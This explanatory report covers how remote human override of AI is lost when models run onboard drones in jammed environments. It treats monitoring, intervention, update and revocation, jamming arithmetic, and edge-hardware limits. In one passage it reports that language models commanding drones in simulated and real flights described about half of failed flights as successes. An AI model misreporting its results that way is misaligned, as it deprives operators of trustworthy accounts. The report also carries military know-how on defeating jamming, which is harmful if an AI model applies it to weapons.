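# Onboard AI models in contested environments and the loss of remote human override

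## What remote override consists of

Remote override is the ability of people elsewhere to monitor, redirect, update or stop an AI system while it is in use. A company that serves a chatbot from its own data centre has this ability almost by default. It is harder to keep when the model runs on a drone, a spacecraft, an underwater vehicle or somebody's laptop, and harder still in a contested environment, where an opponent tries to block or falsify communication and navigation signals.

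Two versions of a drone can use the same AI model but differ in how much control their crews have after launch. The first version sends its camera picture by radio to a server, where the model works out what is in the picture and sends back steering commands. During the flight, the crew can watch the picture, overrule the model's commands, swap the model for a better one without touching the aircraft, and permanently disconnect the aircraft from the model. The second version runs the model on an onboard computer and has no radio, so its crew can do these things only before launch.

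If someone jams the first drone's link, the crew still have full control of the model, which is still on their server, but neither they nor the model can reach the aircraft. The aircraft then follows its lost-link behaviour, the instructions its designers gave it for when commands stop arriving.

Russia's V2U strike drone, used in the war in Ukraine, has been reported both with and without a remote link. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reported in June 2025 that the drone carries its computer on board. Operators of the early version could take manual control through a mobile phone network, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone*. Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* later cited the radio specialist Serhii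 Beskrestnov, who described at least three units without a modem. One specialist's account of a few units is thin evidence about the whole fleet, but it is enough to show that the design exists. An onboard model does not by itself prevent remote override, because whether to include a link is a separate design decision. The early V2U ran its own model, and operators could still take over.

### Where a model runs

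Current AI models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in their weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections between a network's nodes. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights, which then play a large part in determining the model's output for a given input. For questions of control, the weights can be treated as a file, and anyone with that file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Running the model on an input to produce an output is called inference.

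Inference can run in the cloud (loosely, computers in data centres that users reach over a network) or on an edge chip, a processor that is small enough and uses little enough power to sit in the device itself. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, the V2U's computer is built around an NVIDIA Jetson, one of a line of single-board computers that suit drones because they are small and cheap for the computing power they deliver.

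They do not suit every model. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which may still need more than 500 megabytes of memory after aggressive compression. The top models are very roughly two thousand times larger, and even the small one strains mobile hardware.

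A closed model's weights stay on servers that the company controls or has approved, and customers send inputs and receive outputs. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run them, even without an internet connection.

### Four functions that fail separately

The first drone's crew could do four things. Monitoring is seeing what the system does, intervention is commanding it, update is changing its model, and revocation is withdrawing its ability to run. Intervention and revocation are easy to confuse because both can stop the machine, but a stop order ends one flight and leaves the drone able to fly the next day, whereas revocation is supposed to keep it from running again.

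Monitoring, stop orders, updates and revocation place different demands on a communications link. Monitoring sends data from the machine to people, and live video requires a lot of it. A stop order sends very little data in the other direction, but it is worthless if it arrives late. Updates are large but can usually wait until the machine returns. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) puts a full set of weights at gigabytes and an adapter, a small add-on that modifies a model, at megabytes. Revocation takes very little data but is difficult because it has to reach every copy, including copies that nobody has listed.

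A link that is too slow or too rare for one function may therefore be good enough for another. An uncrewed submarine is the standard example. Seawater absorbs most radio signals, so while the vessel is deep, its base cannot see what it is doing or intervene, for example by calling it back. In port, technicians can connect a cable to read the logs, load a new model or remove the old one. The base can therefore still update or revoke the model, but it must wait until the vessel returns. Monitoring is limited to reading the logs afterward, which helps with the next update but not with the voyage they record.

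The user of a downloaded language model can close the program at any moment, but its developer cannot. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer who hosts a model can do: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. Toh and Jain want the most capable models kept off public download, but people who work on managing open releases describe the same situation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says the developer has no central point from which to observe use and no way to retract the model.

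A developer can still do some monitoring indirectly, by looking at the modified versions that people post publicly and guessing at the rest. It can also still offer updates by publishing a better version, which users can install or ignore. Revocation has the worst prospects. Even a user who agrees to delete the weights cannot prove having done so, because, as *The Closing Window* notes, verifiable deletion is an unsolved problem.

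Assessing remote override therefore requires asking who holds each function, not only whether an override exists. This question was partly at issue in a 2026 court case. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for "any lawful use", and in March the department declared Claude a supply chain risk. Among other things, the department worried that Anthropic might change or disable the model. According to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), Anthropic replied that it has no remote "kill switch", that its staff cannot see what military users type or log in to alter or disable the model during an operation, and that it can deliver updates only with the approval of the government and the cloud provider. In April it told an appeals court that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is on classified military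 networks, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026).

These statements come from a litigant with every reason to make them. If they are accurate, the maker has completely lost the ability to monitor and intervene, and keeps only partial control over updates, which depends on other people's consent. The court considered that remaining control important and upheld the exclusion on September 25, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also reports. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the two judges in the majority answered the kill-switch argument by observing that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in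 amber." A customer who needs new versions therefore remains exposed to whoever makes them, even if nobody can access the version now running.

In this case, the customer controlled revocation. The department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days at the latest. That is a long time for a function people tend to picture as a switch, especially since the department had authority over the systems.

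### Five connectivity regimes

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis classify deployments by connectivity, from C0 to C4. They had AI assistants on small devices in mind, but the scheme also applies reasonably well to weapons. The table gives their definitions, with examples added for this report.

| Regime | Connection | Where inference runs | How updates arrive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Persistent broadband to the cloud | In the cloud, or split | Continuously, managed by the provider | A chatbot in a web browser |
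| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud within reach, but speed or privacy favours local computing | On the device, with the cloud as fallback | Frequent synchronisation | A phone assistant that passes hard requests to a server |
| C2, offline-capable | Works offline, synchronises periodically | On the device | In scheduled windows | A survey submarine that takes on new software in port |
| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way connection | On the device | As signed files over controlled channels or media | A power-plant assistant behind a one-way gateway |
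| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection to outside networks | On the device, with everything loaded beforehand | By hand, under controlled procedures | A document assistant on a computer in a sealed room |

The scheme is a proposal, not an established standard, as its two authors acknowledge. Both work for securagen.ai, which develops commercial software in this area, though they state that they prepared the framework independently of any product. Nothing in the scheme looks slanted by their employment, but it does have limits for this report.

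The C levels describe how people have set up a system more than its state at a given moment. They don't measure link quality, since C0 and C1 may have exactly the same connection and differ only in where inference runs. A drone built for C1 does not become a C4 system when someone jams it. A C4 system has its knowledge loaded beforehand and a procedure for bringing in more, while the jammed drone has only what it was carrying when it lost the signal.

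The larger gap is that the table covers inference, updates and trust but has no column for stopping the system. Knowing a system's regime therefore helps a good deal in understanding how it can be updated, but much less in understanding whether anyone can intervene. In the sealed room, nobody outside can stop the assistant, but the person at the keyboard can pull the plug. A drone flying without a radio is equally cut off from outside networks, and nobody is next to it to stop it. The table would place the two close together, perhaps in the same class, despite the enormous difference in risk.

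C3 contains one clear example of how these functions can exist separately. A one-way gateway, or data diode, lets data pass in only one direction. If it points inward, people outside can send updates but can't see what happens to them. An outward-pointing one lets them monitor the system but not change it.

### Why the link is missing

Operators lose their links for three kinds of reason, the first of which is enemy interference. Ukrainian drones can now finish a mission after Russian electronic warfare has cut them off from their operators, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (roughly, "Even though the Russians are jamming communications", 2026).

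The second is the distance or medium between the machine and its operators, such as the long path to another planet, seawater, or rock. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis name maritime settings and remote infrastructure, and Zhao and colleagues add offshore platforms. Both papers also mention disaster zones, which belong here because the ground stations are down.

The third is the user's own choice. Many people disconnect an AI system on purpose because they handle medical or legal documents, because data-protection rules push them to keep processing in-house, or because they do not want to depend on a provider. Toh and Jain worry about open weights but still count local and private use among the benefits.

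The cause of a disconnection determines who controls its timing. A submarine's crew ashore knows the dive plan, so they can schedule all human decisions for before or after the dive. Someone who chooses to work offline is normally sitting at the machine. An enemy, by contrast, will cut the link when the operator most needs it.

Suppose a link works 99 percent of the time and an operator has to send a single stop order. If outages are unrelated to the need for the order, the order will fail about once in a hundred cases. Outages caused by earthquakes or broken antennas are like this, because their timing doesn't depend on what the drone is doing. But if an opponent keeps a jammer silent until the drone is close, the order may fail nearly every time, even though the link's average over the whole flight still looks excellent. Reliability figures from peacetime use are therefore almost useless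 for predicting how often orders will fail against such an opponent.

The three causes can overlap. A user who downloads a model in order to misuse it has chosen to disconnect, but from the maker's point of view that user is also the opponent, and can cut the connection at any time. The V2U's builders appear to have removed the modem themselves, which makes the disconnection a choice, but the advantage Beskrestnov saw in it was protection against jamming. With no channel on board, he said, "there is nothing to suppress." The drone is out of contact from launch, so the enemy can't choose when to cut it off, and its own side has no way to call it back.

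## How jamming breaks the control link, and the ways around it

A remotely piloted drone usually relies on three radio signals. The control uplink carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and the video downlink carries the camera picture back. The third signal comes from navigation satellites such as GPS, and the drone uses it to work out its position. Without the uplink the pilot can't intervene, and losing the downlink removes most of the pilot's ability to monitor the drone. Satellite navigation isn't part of remote override, but a drone that has stopped receiving commands often needs it to find its way home.

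Jamming means transmitting a strong signal, often just noise, on the frequency a receiver is using, so that the receiver can no longer pick out the signal it needs. If the uplink fails first, the drone stops responding, though the pilot can still see its video. When the downlink fails first, commands still reach the drone but the pilot can't see where it is going, which is nearly as bad for a first-person-view (FPV) drone because the pilot steers it by live video.

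Spoofing is the transmission of a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. It mostly affects satellite navigation, because civilian signals follow a published format and many receivers cannot check who sent them. A spoofed receiver reports the wrong position without warning, so the drone may fly steadily in the wrong direction, whereas a jammed receiver reports that it has no position. An opponent could also try to take over the drone by spoofing the uplink, but a link that authenticates its commands will reject forgeries. Authentication does not prevent jamming, because a jammer does not need the drone to accept its signal.

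### Power and distance

In free space, the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance it has travelled. The strength of the jamming relative to the wanted signal is therefore:

J/S = (Pj Gj / Ps Gs) × (ds / dj)²

J and S are the jamming power and the signal power at the receiver. Pj and Ps are the powers that the jammer and the operator transmit. Gj and Gs are their antenna gains, which measure how strongly each antenna concentrates its power toward the receiver, and dj and ds are their distances from the receiver. The formula assumes that nothing blocks either signal and that the drone's antenna is equally sensitive in the directions of the jammer and the operator.

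Suppose an operator transmits 1 watt from 10 km away, the jammer transmits 10 watts from 1 km away, and their antenna gains are equal. The jammer's higher power makes its signal 10 times stronger, and its shorter distance multiplies that by 100, so the jamming arrives 1,000 times stronger than the commands. This ratio is 30 decibels (dB), since every 10 dB is another factor of ten.

The imbalance grows during the flight. If a drone flies straight from its operator toward a jammer 11 km away, the operator's signal is still about twice as strong as the jamming after 2 km. The two are equal at roughly 2.6 km, and beyond that the jamming increasingly overpowers the operator's signal, so an attack drone is most likely to lose its commands as it nears the target.

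Jamming is weaker at the downlink's receiver, which is beside the pilot, 11 km from the jammer. If the drone transmits its video at 1 watt from 10 km away, the jamming at the receiver is only about 8 times stronger than the video signal. The video may still fail before the control link because it carries far more data.

The reason is spread spectrum, the standard defence. The transmitter spreads its signal over a much wider band than the data needs, in a pattern that the receiver also knows. The receiver uses the pattern to recombine the signal, while the jamming stays spread out. The advantage, called processing gain, is roughly the bandwidth divided by the data rate. Commands at 10 kilobits per second, spread over 10 megahertz, gain a factor of 1,000. In the example, that only makes them as strong as the jamming, and most receivers need the signal to be several times stronger. At 3 km from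 the jammer, the same commands are about 14 times stronger than the jamming after processing, so the link should work. Video at 5 megabits per second in the same band gains only a factor of 2, which leaves the jamming 4 times stronger than the video signal.

Spread spectrum can therefore shrink the area a jammer covers, and it protects commands much better than video. But a jammer that is close enough or powerful enough can still break the link. A strong enough signal also overloads the receiver's electronics before the receiver can use the pattern to filter out the jamming.

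Satellite navigation is much more vulnerable to jamming. The civilian GPS signal has a processing gain of about 43 dB, but the satellites are about 20,000 km away. A jammer 1 km from the drone with one-fiftieth of a satellite's effective power is still 8 million times (69 dB) stronger at the receiver, which is why small devices do so much damage. Goncharuk (2025) writes in *Chasing True AI Autonomy* that gadgets for disrupting GPS cost a few dozen dollars, and that Russian jamming and spoofing have drastically reduced the effectiveness of Western precision munitions in Ukraine.

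### Five ways around a jammer

| Method | Cost | Range | Human control that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency hopping | A better radio | Shrinks near a strong jammer | Full while the link holds, though video may fail before commands |
| Relay | A second aircraft or a mast, which the enemy can attack | Longer than a direct link | Full while the relay survives |
| Satellite link | A terminal and a subscription | Hundreds of kilometres | Full for as long as the network's owner allows it |
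| Fibre-optic cable | A spool of over a kilogram and a smaller payload | Usually 15–25 km | Full until the cable breaks |
| Onboard autonomy | A computer, software and testing | As far as the battery or fuel lasts | Whatever people decided before the link failed |

Frequency hopping is a form of spread spectrum in which the radio jumps between channels in a sequence that both ends know. The jammer must either divide its power among all the channels or leave some clear. A relay instead shortens the distance the signal travels to reach the drone. A signal from a relay 2 km away arrives 25 times stronger than one from an operator 10 km away, which reduces the 1,000-fold disadvantage to 40-fold. Neither method changes what the pilot can do, so they are the natural first things to try.

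A satellite terminal points upward, so it picks up relatively little from a jammer on the ground. Ukraine's mid-range strike drones, which operate at ranges of 50 to 300 km, depend on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink network. In October 2026 they lost much of that service without any jamming. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drones Were Hit by a 10-Day Starlink Speed Limit*, terminals that had kept their connection at nearly 470 km/h began dropping it at 60 km/h in the early hours of October 14. By that evening the limit was 161 km/h, and normal service returned only on October 24. In NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption*, a commander describes video feeds stopping while the drones were on their way to targets. Successful strikes fell sharply the same day.

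Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, which was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) also reports that a senior US official denied the president ever made such a request, which leaves open whether someone else did. According to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), ordinary terminals in the area had already been losing their connection above about 70 km/h since an earlier effort to shut out Russian users, and special military accounts exempted Ukrainian forces. Whoever controls those exemptions can cut pilots off from their drones but cannot fly the drones. Militarnyi's source, who runs the drone department of a Ukrainian charity, had not ruled out a software fault. He also pointed out that the limit could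 not affect the refinery attacks, because Starlink does not serve Ukrainian forces over Russia.

Fibre-optic cable replaces the radio link. It unwinds behind the drone and carries commands and video. Crews often can't tell whether a blank screen means a jammer, a hill, a fault or a hit, so counts of drones lost to jamming may be unreliable. The number of fibre-optic drones that both armies now buy is better evidence of how badly jamming hurts them. Ukraine's military received 374,000 through its procurement agency in 2025, and over 92 percent of that number in less than four months of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). The monthly average rose from about 31,000 to at least 86,000. In Russia, the head of one drone producer put national output at more than 50,000 a month in September 2025, according to RBC-Ukraine's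 *Russia doubles fiber-optic drone production in 2025, ISW says* (2025).

The share of all drones that use fibre-optic cable is less certain. A Ukrainian analyst in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) put it at no more than 15 percent across the whole front in January. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) gave 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia in April. By September the share in Ukraine's National Guard had risen from about a fifth to 70 percent, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (2026), but that is only one service. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine puts the country's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year. At the early 2026 pace, fibre-optic deliveries would be roughly an eighth of that, which is closer to the January figure than to StrategyPage's. Use has clearly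 grown fast, and it varies a lot between units.

The Atlantic Council credits Russian drones controlled by fibre-optic cable with helping to make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable before Ukraine withdrew in March 2025. Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles there than Russia did, many of them supply trucks and personnel carriers.

Fibre-optic cable also has drawbacks. Ukrainska Pravda's interviews describe defective spools, fibre that doesn't unwind properly and ground stations that don't work with one another's drones. Some crews reach 40 to 50 km, but others still lack drones that work reliably at 15 to 20 km. The Institute for the Study of War, reporting on plans to put cable on Russia's Molniya drones, cited a warning that it would reduce their range and warhead size. Russia still went ahead, and NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters,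 immune to jamming* (2026) reports growing use of them in November. The personal website OSINTukraine (2026) reported in March that optical fibre had become three to six times more expensive in two months, partly because builders of AI data centres were competing for it.

Onboard autonomy lets a drone continue its attack when the link fails. In its most limited form, it controls only the last stretch. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian drone. The drone loses its signal several times on the way. The display then shows that the drone is waiting for someone to confirm a target, and after the lock it flies to that point with no further input. The pilot still chooses the target but cannot reconsider it after the lock. This method may cost less than cable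 and leaves room for a heavier payload. But a pilot still has to bring the drone close enough to lock on, and the system cannot aim for a particular weak spot on a vehicle.

Matthew Corbett, a US Army intelligence officer writing for the Modern War Institute, proposes a version for reconnaissance. Before launch, the crew loads a list of areas to search and objects to look for. If jamming cuts the link, the drone searches those areas by itself, then flies back toward its operator until it regains contact and can report what it found. The crew therefore regains control before anyone fires on the target. The V2U drones without modems don't give their crews this chance to review a target.

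### Whether to cut the tether

Goncharuk wants Western forces to stop depending on links. He defines a truly autonomous system as one that carries out an entire mission without human instructions or outside data, and he calls anything that needs a remote operator or GPS remote control "with some fancy features". He stands to gain from the change because he runs a company that develops autonomous systems for drones and robots, but his arguments can be checked against the alternatives.

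His main argument is that without a dependable link or GPS signal, onboard intelligence is "the only option". This is wrong within 25 km, where a cable can replace the radio link, as it does on several hundred thousand drones. His case is much stronger at longer range, and the Starshield episode, ten months after his article, strengthened it further. Satellites gave Ukrainian pilots live control far behind the front, until a decision made in another country took most of it away overnight.

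Goncharuk also cites the shortage of pilots, who need at least three months of training to reach a basic level. Cable doesn't solve this problem. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian brigade that observed Russian forces near Kharkiv still flying mostly by radio because they lacked trained drone operators. Autonomy could help, but part of the benefit Goncharuk describes is that one person could supervise several drones, and that person would need a link to all of them. The future forces he imagines would need even more links to share data and decisions in real time. He seems to want machines that use a link when they have one but can continue without it.

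Ground robots are his best example. Nearly 47 percent of Ukrainian ground-robot missions deliver supplies or evacuate the wounded, he writes, and a robot that loses its signal can leave a casualty stranded under fire. Driving home without a signal is a modest kind of autonomy that few people are likely to oppose. He also proposes that machines should choose their own missions within five years, but jamming is only a reason to let a machine finish the task that someone gave it.

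Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, takes the opposite position and wants a human "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises the machine and can step in. He says this preference is "more than a normative one". The alternatives above partly support him. A pilot steering by cable can aim for a weak point that automatic guidance would miss, and can call off an attack if the situation changes. Even Corbett's self-directed scout is useless until it regains contact.

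The words "for the U.S." in Schwencke's title also matter because the US government controls Starshield, so American crews are much less exposed than Ukrainian ones to a foreign government switching off their link. An enemy could still disrupt it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the tether the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, and Goncharuk notes that US planners expect communications in an Indo-Pacific war to be heavily contested or denied. In such a war, a strict requirement for a tether would ground many drones unless commanders dropped it.

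A third proposal moves the human decision to before launch. Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) declares human approval of every lethal engagement "effectively dead" and would hold commanders responsible for choosing the drone's program and marking on a map where it may operate. This needs no link during the flight, so jamming cannot defeat it, and someone remains accountable for the result. It works best when the target area is unlikely to change, as with a fortified position that civilians left long ago. On a road still in use, a bus may enter the marked area after launch, when the commander can no longer change the area's boundaries.

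## Fitting a model onto the machine

A drone operating without its link has to rely on its onboard computer. The computer's weight reduces the payload the drone can carry, and it draws on the same power supply as the motors. A small drone can therefore run only a small model, and developers usually have to compress even that to fit.

### Weight, power and heat

*Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) divides drones into size classes. A standard drone is about 50 cm across, weighs at least a kilogram, uses 100 watts or more and can carry a desktop-class processor. A micro drone weighs around 500 grams and uses about 50 watts. A nano-drone weighs around 10 grams, uses about 5 watts and has room only for a microcontroller, the kind of chip that runs a washing machine.

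In *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three computers for a drone that has to keep its distance from people. An Intel mini-PC weighed 256 grams without its case and drew more than 40 watts. NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano drew 15 watts, but its 8 GB of memory could not hold all their software. They chose the 16 GB Orin NX, which weighs about 180 grams with its carrier board and draws 25 watts. On a 500-gram drone, that board would add more than a third to the weight. It would also raise the power demand from about 50 to 75 watts, so a battery that lasted 30 minutes would last 20, before counting the extra weight.

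Nano-drones have far less power to spare for onboard computing. According to *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), their electronics typically get 5 to 15 percent of total power, and adding a 5-gram board that steers the drone by camera cuts flight time from about 440 seconds to 340.

Almost all the power a chip uses turns into heat, and a chip that gets too hot slows itself down. In *Computing on the Fly*, a report from an expert workshop on civilian drones, Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) warn that this makes response times erratic just when the flight controls have the least margin for error. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) repeatedly timed language models on a Qualcomm robotics board. Response times barely changed, even though the graphics chip reached 84 °C. But the board was in a remote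 test facility, and a sealed casing in summer would be a harder test.

### Memory and speed

A model's weights have to fit in the board's memory. Eight billion parameters take 16 GB at 16 bits each and 4 GB at 4 bits each, so an 8 GB board can hold only the 4-bit version.

Speed depends largely on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it normally reads all its weights once for each token. This sets an upper limit:

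tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the weights

The original Orin Nano reads 68 GB per second from memory, so a 4 GB model can produce at most 17 tokens a second. At that rate, a decision of 40 tokens, about two short sentences, takes roughly 2.4 seconds. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 59 metres in that time.

These figures are out of date for new boards. A software update raised the Orin Nano's bandwidth to 102 GB per second, and NVIDIA's *Introduction to Jetson* lists much faster modules. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to the same 4 GB model.

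| Module | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Most tokens per second | Flight during 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano, original | 8 GB | 68 GB/s | 7–15 W | 17 | 59 m |
| Orin Nano, current | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 7–25 W | 26 | 39 m |
| Orin NX | 16 GB | 102 GB/s | 10–40 W | 26 | 39 m |
| AGX Orin | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 15–60 W | 51 | 20 m |
| Thor T5000 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W | 68 | 15 m |

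Real boards fall somewhat short of the limit. In NVIDIA's tests, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model at 4 bits produced 14 tokens a second on the original Orin Nano and 19 on the updated one. At 19 tokens a second, the 40-token decision takes 2.1 seconds, during which the drone covers 52 metres.

The formula also leaves out the time the model needs to read its input. Michelson and colleagues gave a 2.6-billion-parameter model descriptions of drone missions and asked for a single letter in reply. On the Qualcomm board, it took a median of 6.3 seconds per question, nearly all of which must have been spent reading. The drone would fly about 158 metres in that time.

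More memory does not make a model run faster. A model that filled the T5000's 128 GB could produce only about two tokens a second, and the drone would fly about 470 metres while waiting for 40 tokens. Mixture-of-experts models partly avoid this slowdown because they use only some of their weights for each token, but the board still has to hold all the weights in memory.

NVIDIA plans to release the T3000 in early 2027, with 32 GB of memory, the same bandwidth as the T5000, and about half its size and power draw. But prices are rising, which matters for single-use drones. The Orin Nano developer kit cost $249 when NVIDIA announced the update, and NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit* page now lists it at $399.

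### How to shrink a model

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a weight can take only sixteen values. Suppose the weights in a small group run from −0.30 to 0.45. Sixteen evenly spaced values cover that range in steps of 0.05, so a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10. The file must also store where each group's range starts and how large the steps are. In a common format, this takes 32 bits for every 64 weights, so a "4-bit" model uses 4.5 bits per weight.

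Simple rounding treats all weights alike. Two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, run sample text through the model first. AWQ uses the sample to find the weights that matter most and rounds those more carefully. GPTQ makes up for rounding errors as it goes by adjusting the weights it has not yet rounded.

Pruning removes weights, or whole parts of the network, that contribute little. *Flight Dynamics to Sensing Modalities* (2025) describes a tiny drone that detects edges beneath it from changes in its own airflow. Pruning cut its network from 123,921 bytes to 14,375, and accuracy fell by 11 percent, to 86 percent. Distillation trains a new, smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Abilities and safeguards that the training examples do not exercise may not carry over to the smaller model. Developers often combine these methods, for example by distilling a model and then quantizing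 it.

The loss of ability varies widely between models. Michelson and colleagues measured it with UAVBench, a set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions. In one question, a drone is searching for survivors near an airport in a growing crosswind, with poor satellite positioning and a 30 percent battery reserve, and the model must choose among seven actions. Reducing precision from 16 bits to 4 lowered the score of Liquid AI's LFM2 by only 1.25 percentage points, but Qwen2.5 3B lost 8 points and SmolLM2 1.7B lost 20. Llama 3.2 3B gained slightly, probably by chance.

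The researchers also ran identical 4-bit files on a Mac and on the Qualcomm board. LFM2 scored 69.3 percent on one and 68.3 percent on the other, but its answers differed on 224 of the 1,999 questions it attempted. When the researchers repeated a sample of these questions, each machine repeated its original answer every time. For another model, the probabilities reported for each option differed by up to 0.17 between the two machines. If a drone acts only when the probability exceeds 0.5, a difference of that size can determine whether it acts, even though the model is the same.

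### Narrow and fast, or broad and slow

Small vision networks have few of these speed problems. In NVIDIA's tests, a standard image classifier processed 158 pictures a second on the updated Orin Nano, or one for every 16 cm of travel at 25 metres per second. But it can only choose among the categories it learned in training. Grounding DINO, which looks for whatever object a user describes in words, processed about 6 pictures a second.

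Vision-language models, which can answer open questions about a picture, are slower still. Four small ones took 2.8 to 7.6 seconds per query on Cai and colleagues' Orin NX. Azimi, Farahani and colleagues found in *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (2026) that even a model with only 256 million parameters needed 2.76 seconds on a Jetson, against 0.72 seconds on a server. But Cai and colleagues' field radio would need about 8 seconds to send one picture, so on a link that slow, running the model on board may be quicker even when nobody is jamming.

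The AI on most Ukrainian attack drones is narrow. Carnegie AI Safety's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* gives the example of the TFL-1, a module costing $150 to $620 that flies the drone to a target the operator has marked. The opinion piece predicts that language models will direct such modules and run whole missions.

In Cai and colleagues' more modest design, a vision network checks the scene ten times a second, and a language model decides only how much space to leave around each kind of object. The software saves each answer, so the language model runs once per category and never steers. In simulated landings among moving people and vehicles, the drone succeeded 34 percent of the time without the language model and 6 percent with it, because malformed or invented answers disrupted the route planner. After the researchers added a safety reference text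 and forced the answers into a fixed format, success rose to 96 percent. A small language model can evidently be useful on a drone, but most of the reliability came from the software around it.

A broader role also makes the model harder to monitor. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes 22 language models commanding drones in more than 1,000 simulated flights and 27 real ones. The models reported about half of the failed flights as successes. An operator who loses the link and reads the log afterward therefore needs the instrument readings as well as the model's account.

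### When today's best models will fit

*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* (2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, finds that general-purpose AI cannot yet match human drone operators. Small models respond quickly but cannot handle many of the complex decisions in battle. Large models can handle them but are too slow for many drone tasks and have not proved reliable in changing conditions. GovAI expects militaries to field less robust systems anyway, especially for non-lethal work and in places without civilians or friendly forces.

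The largest models will probably run outside the drone or on a few large, expensive aircraft, while cheap mass-produced drones carry simpler ones. If so, the most capable models will at first depend on communication links, which gives people some chance to intervene, and the drones that nobody can reach will mostly run simpler models that are worse at judging situations.

GovAI estimates that systems as capable as today's frontier AI won't fit on most drones for at least one to three years. The estimate assumes that current hardware limits and the trend toward more efficient models continue. It covers only whether a drone could physically carry the model. To be useful in combat, the model would still have to respond faster and perform drone tasks better.

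A rough calculation shows how much more efficient models would have to become for the estimate to hold. The top open models take up about a terabyte, so developers would need to shrink one about sixtyfold to match its performance on a 16 GB board, or fourfold a year for three years. On the 128 GB T5000, eightfold would be enough. UAVBench tested nearly 40 models, and Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, performed best. At exactly 4 bits per weight, its weights would take about 118 GB and just fit on the T5000, but at 4.5 bits they would not. It would also be fairly fast, since it uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. But the T5000 can draw as much power as an entire standard drone, and Qwen3-235B is well behind the best models of late 2026. One year therefore looks optimistic for most drones, though less so for large ones.

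GovAI finds that the United States has an advantage in chips but could lose it. Jetsons are the most widely used, including by China and Russia, but makers of rival products claim to offer more computing power, better efficiency or lower prices.

GovAI also warns that Chinese open-weight models may outperform the American models that the US military can put on a drone. The leading American companies keep their weights private, so drone developers cannot train the models further on military data, and the companies' safeguards hinder writing code for military autonomy. The companies put little effort into models that run outside data centres, and may fear that an enemy would recover the weights from a battlefield.

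The evidence for GovAI's warning is mixed for small models. Cai and colleagues, at two American universities, chose a Chinese model with half a billion parameters. But in Michelson and colleagues' tests, the two best text-generating models were American, Google's Gemma 3n and Liquid AI's LFM2. They scored 70 and 68 percent at 4 bits, against 66 percent for the much larger Qwen2.5 7B, which is also an older model. The warning is more convincing for larger models, where American developers have fewer choices if they want both high capability and access to the weights.

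GovAI wants American AI companies to consider building models for small computers and giving vetted defence firms coding tools with fewer guardrails. It acknowledges that this could speed up autonomous weapons, and asks the companies to weigh that risk against the risk of depending on Chinese products. It also advises the US military to keep training large numbers of pilots for the foreseeable future.

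### What compression does to refusals

A developer cannot police a copy of its model running on somebody else's machine, so preventing misuse depends largely on whether the model itself refuses harmful requests. Developers usually test for these refusals before the model is compressed, and a third party often makes the compressed copy.

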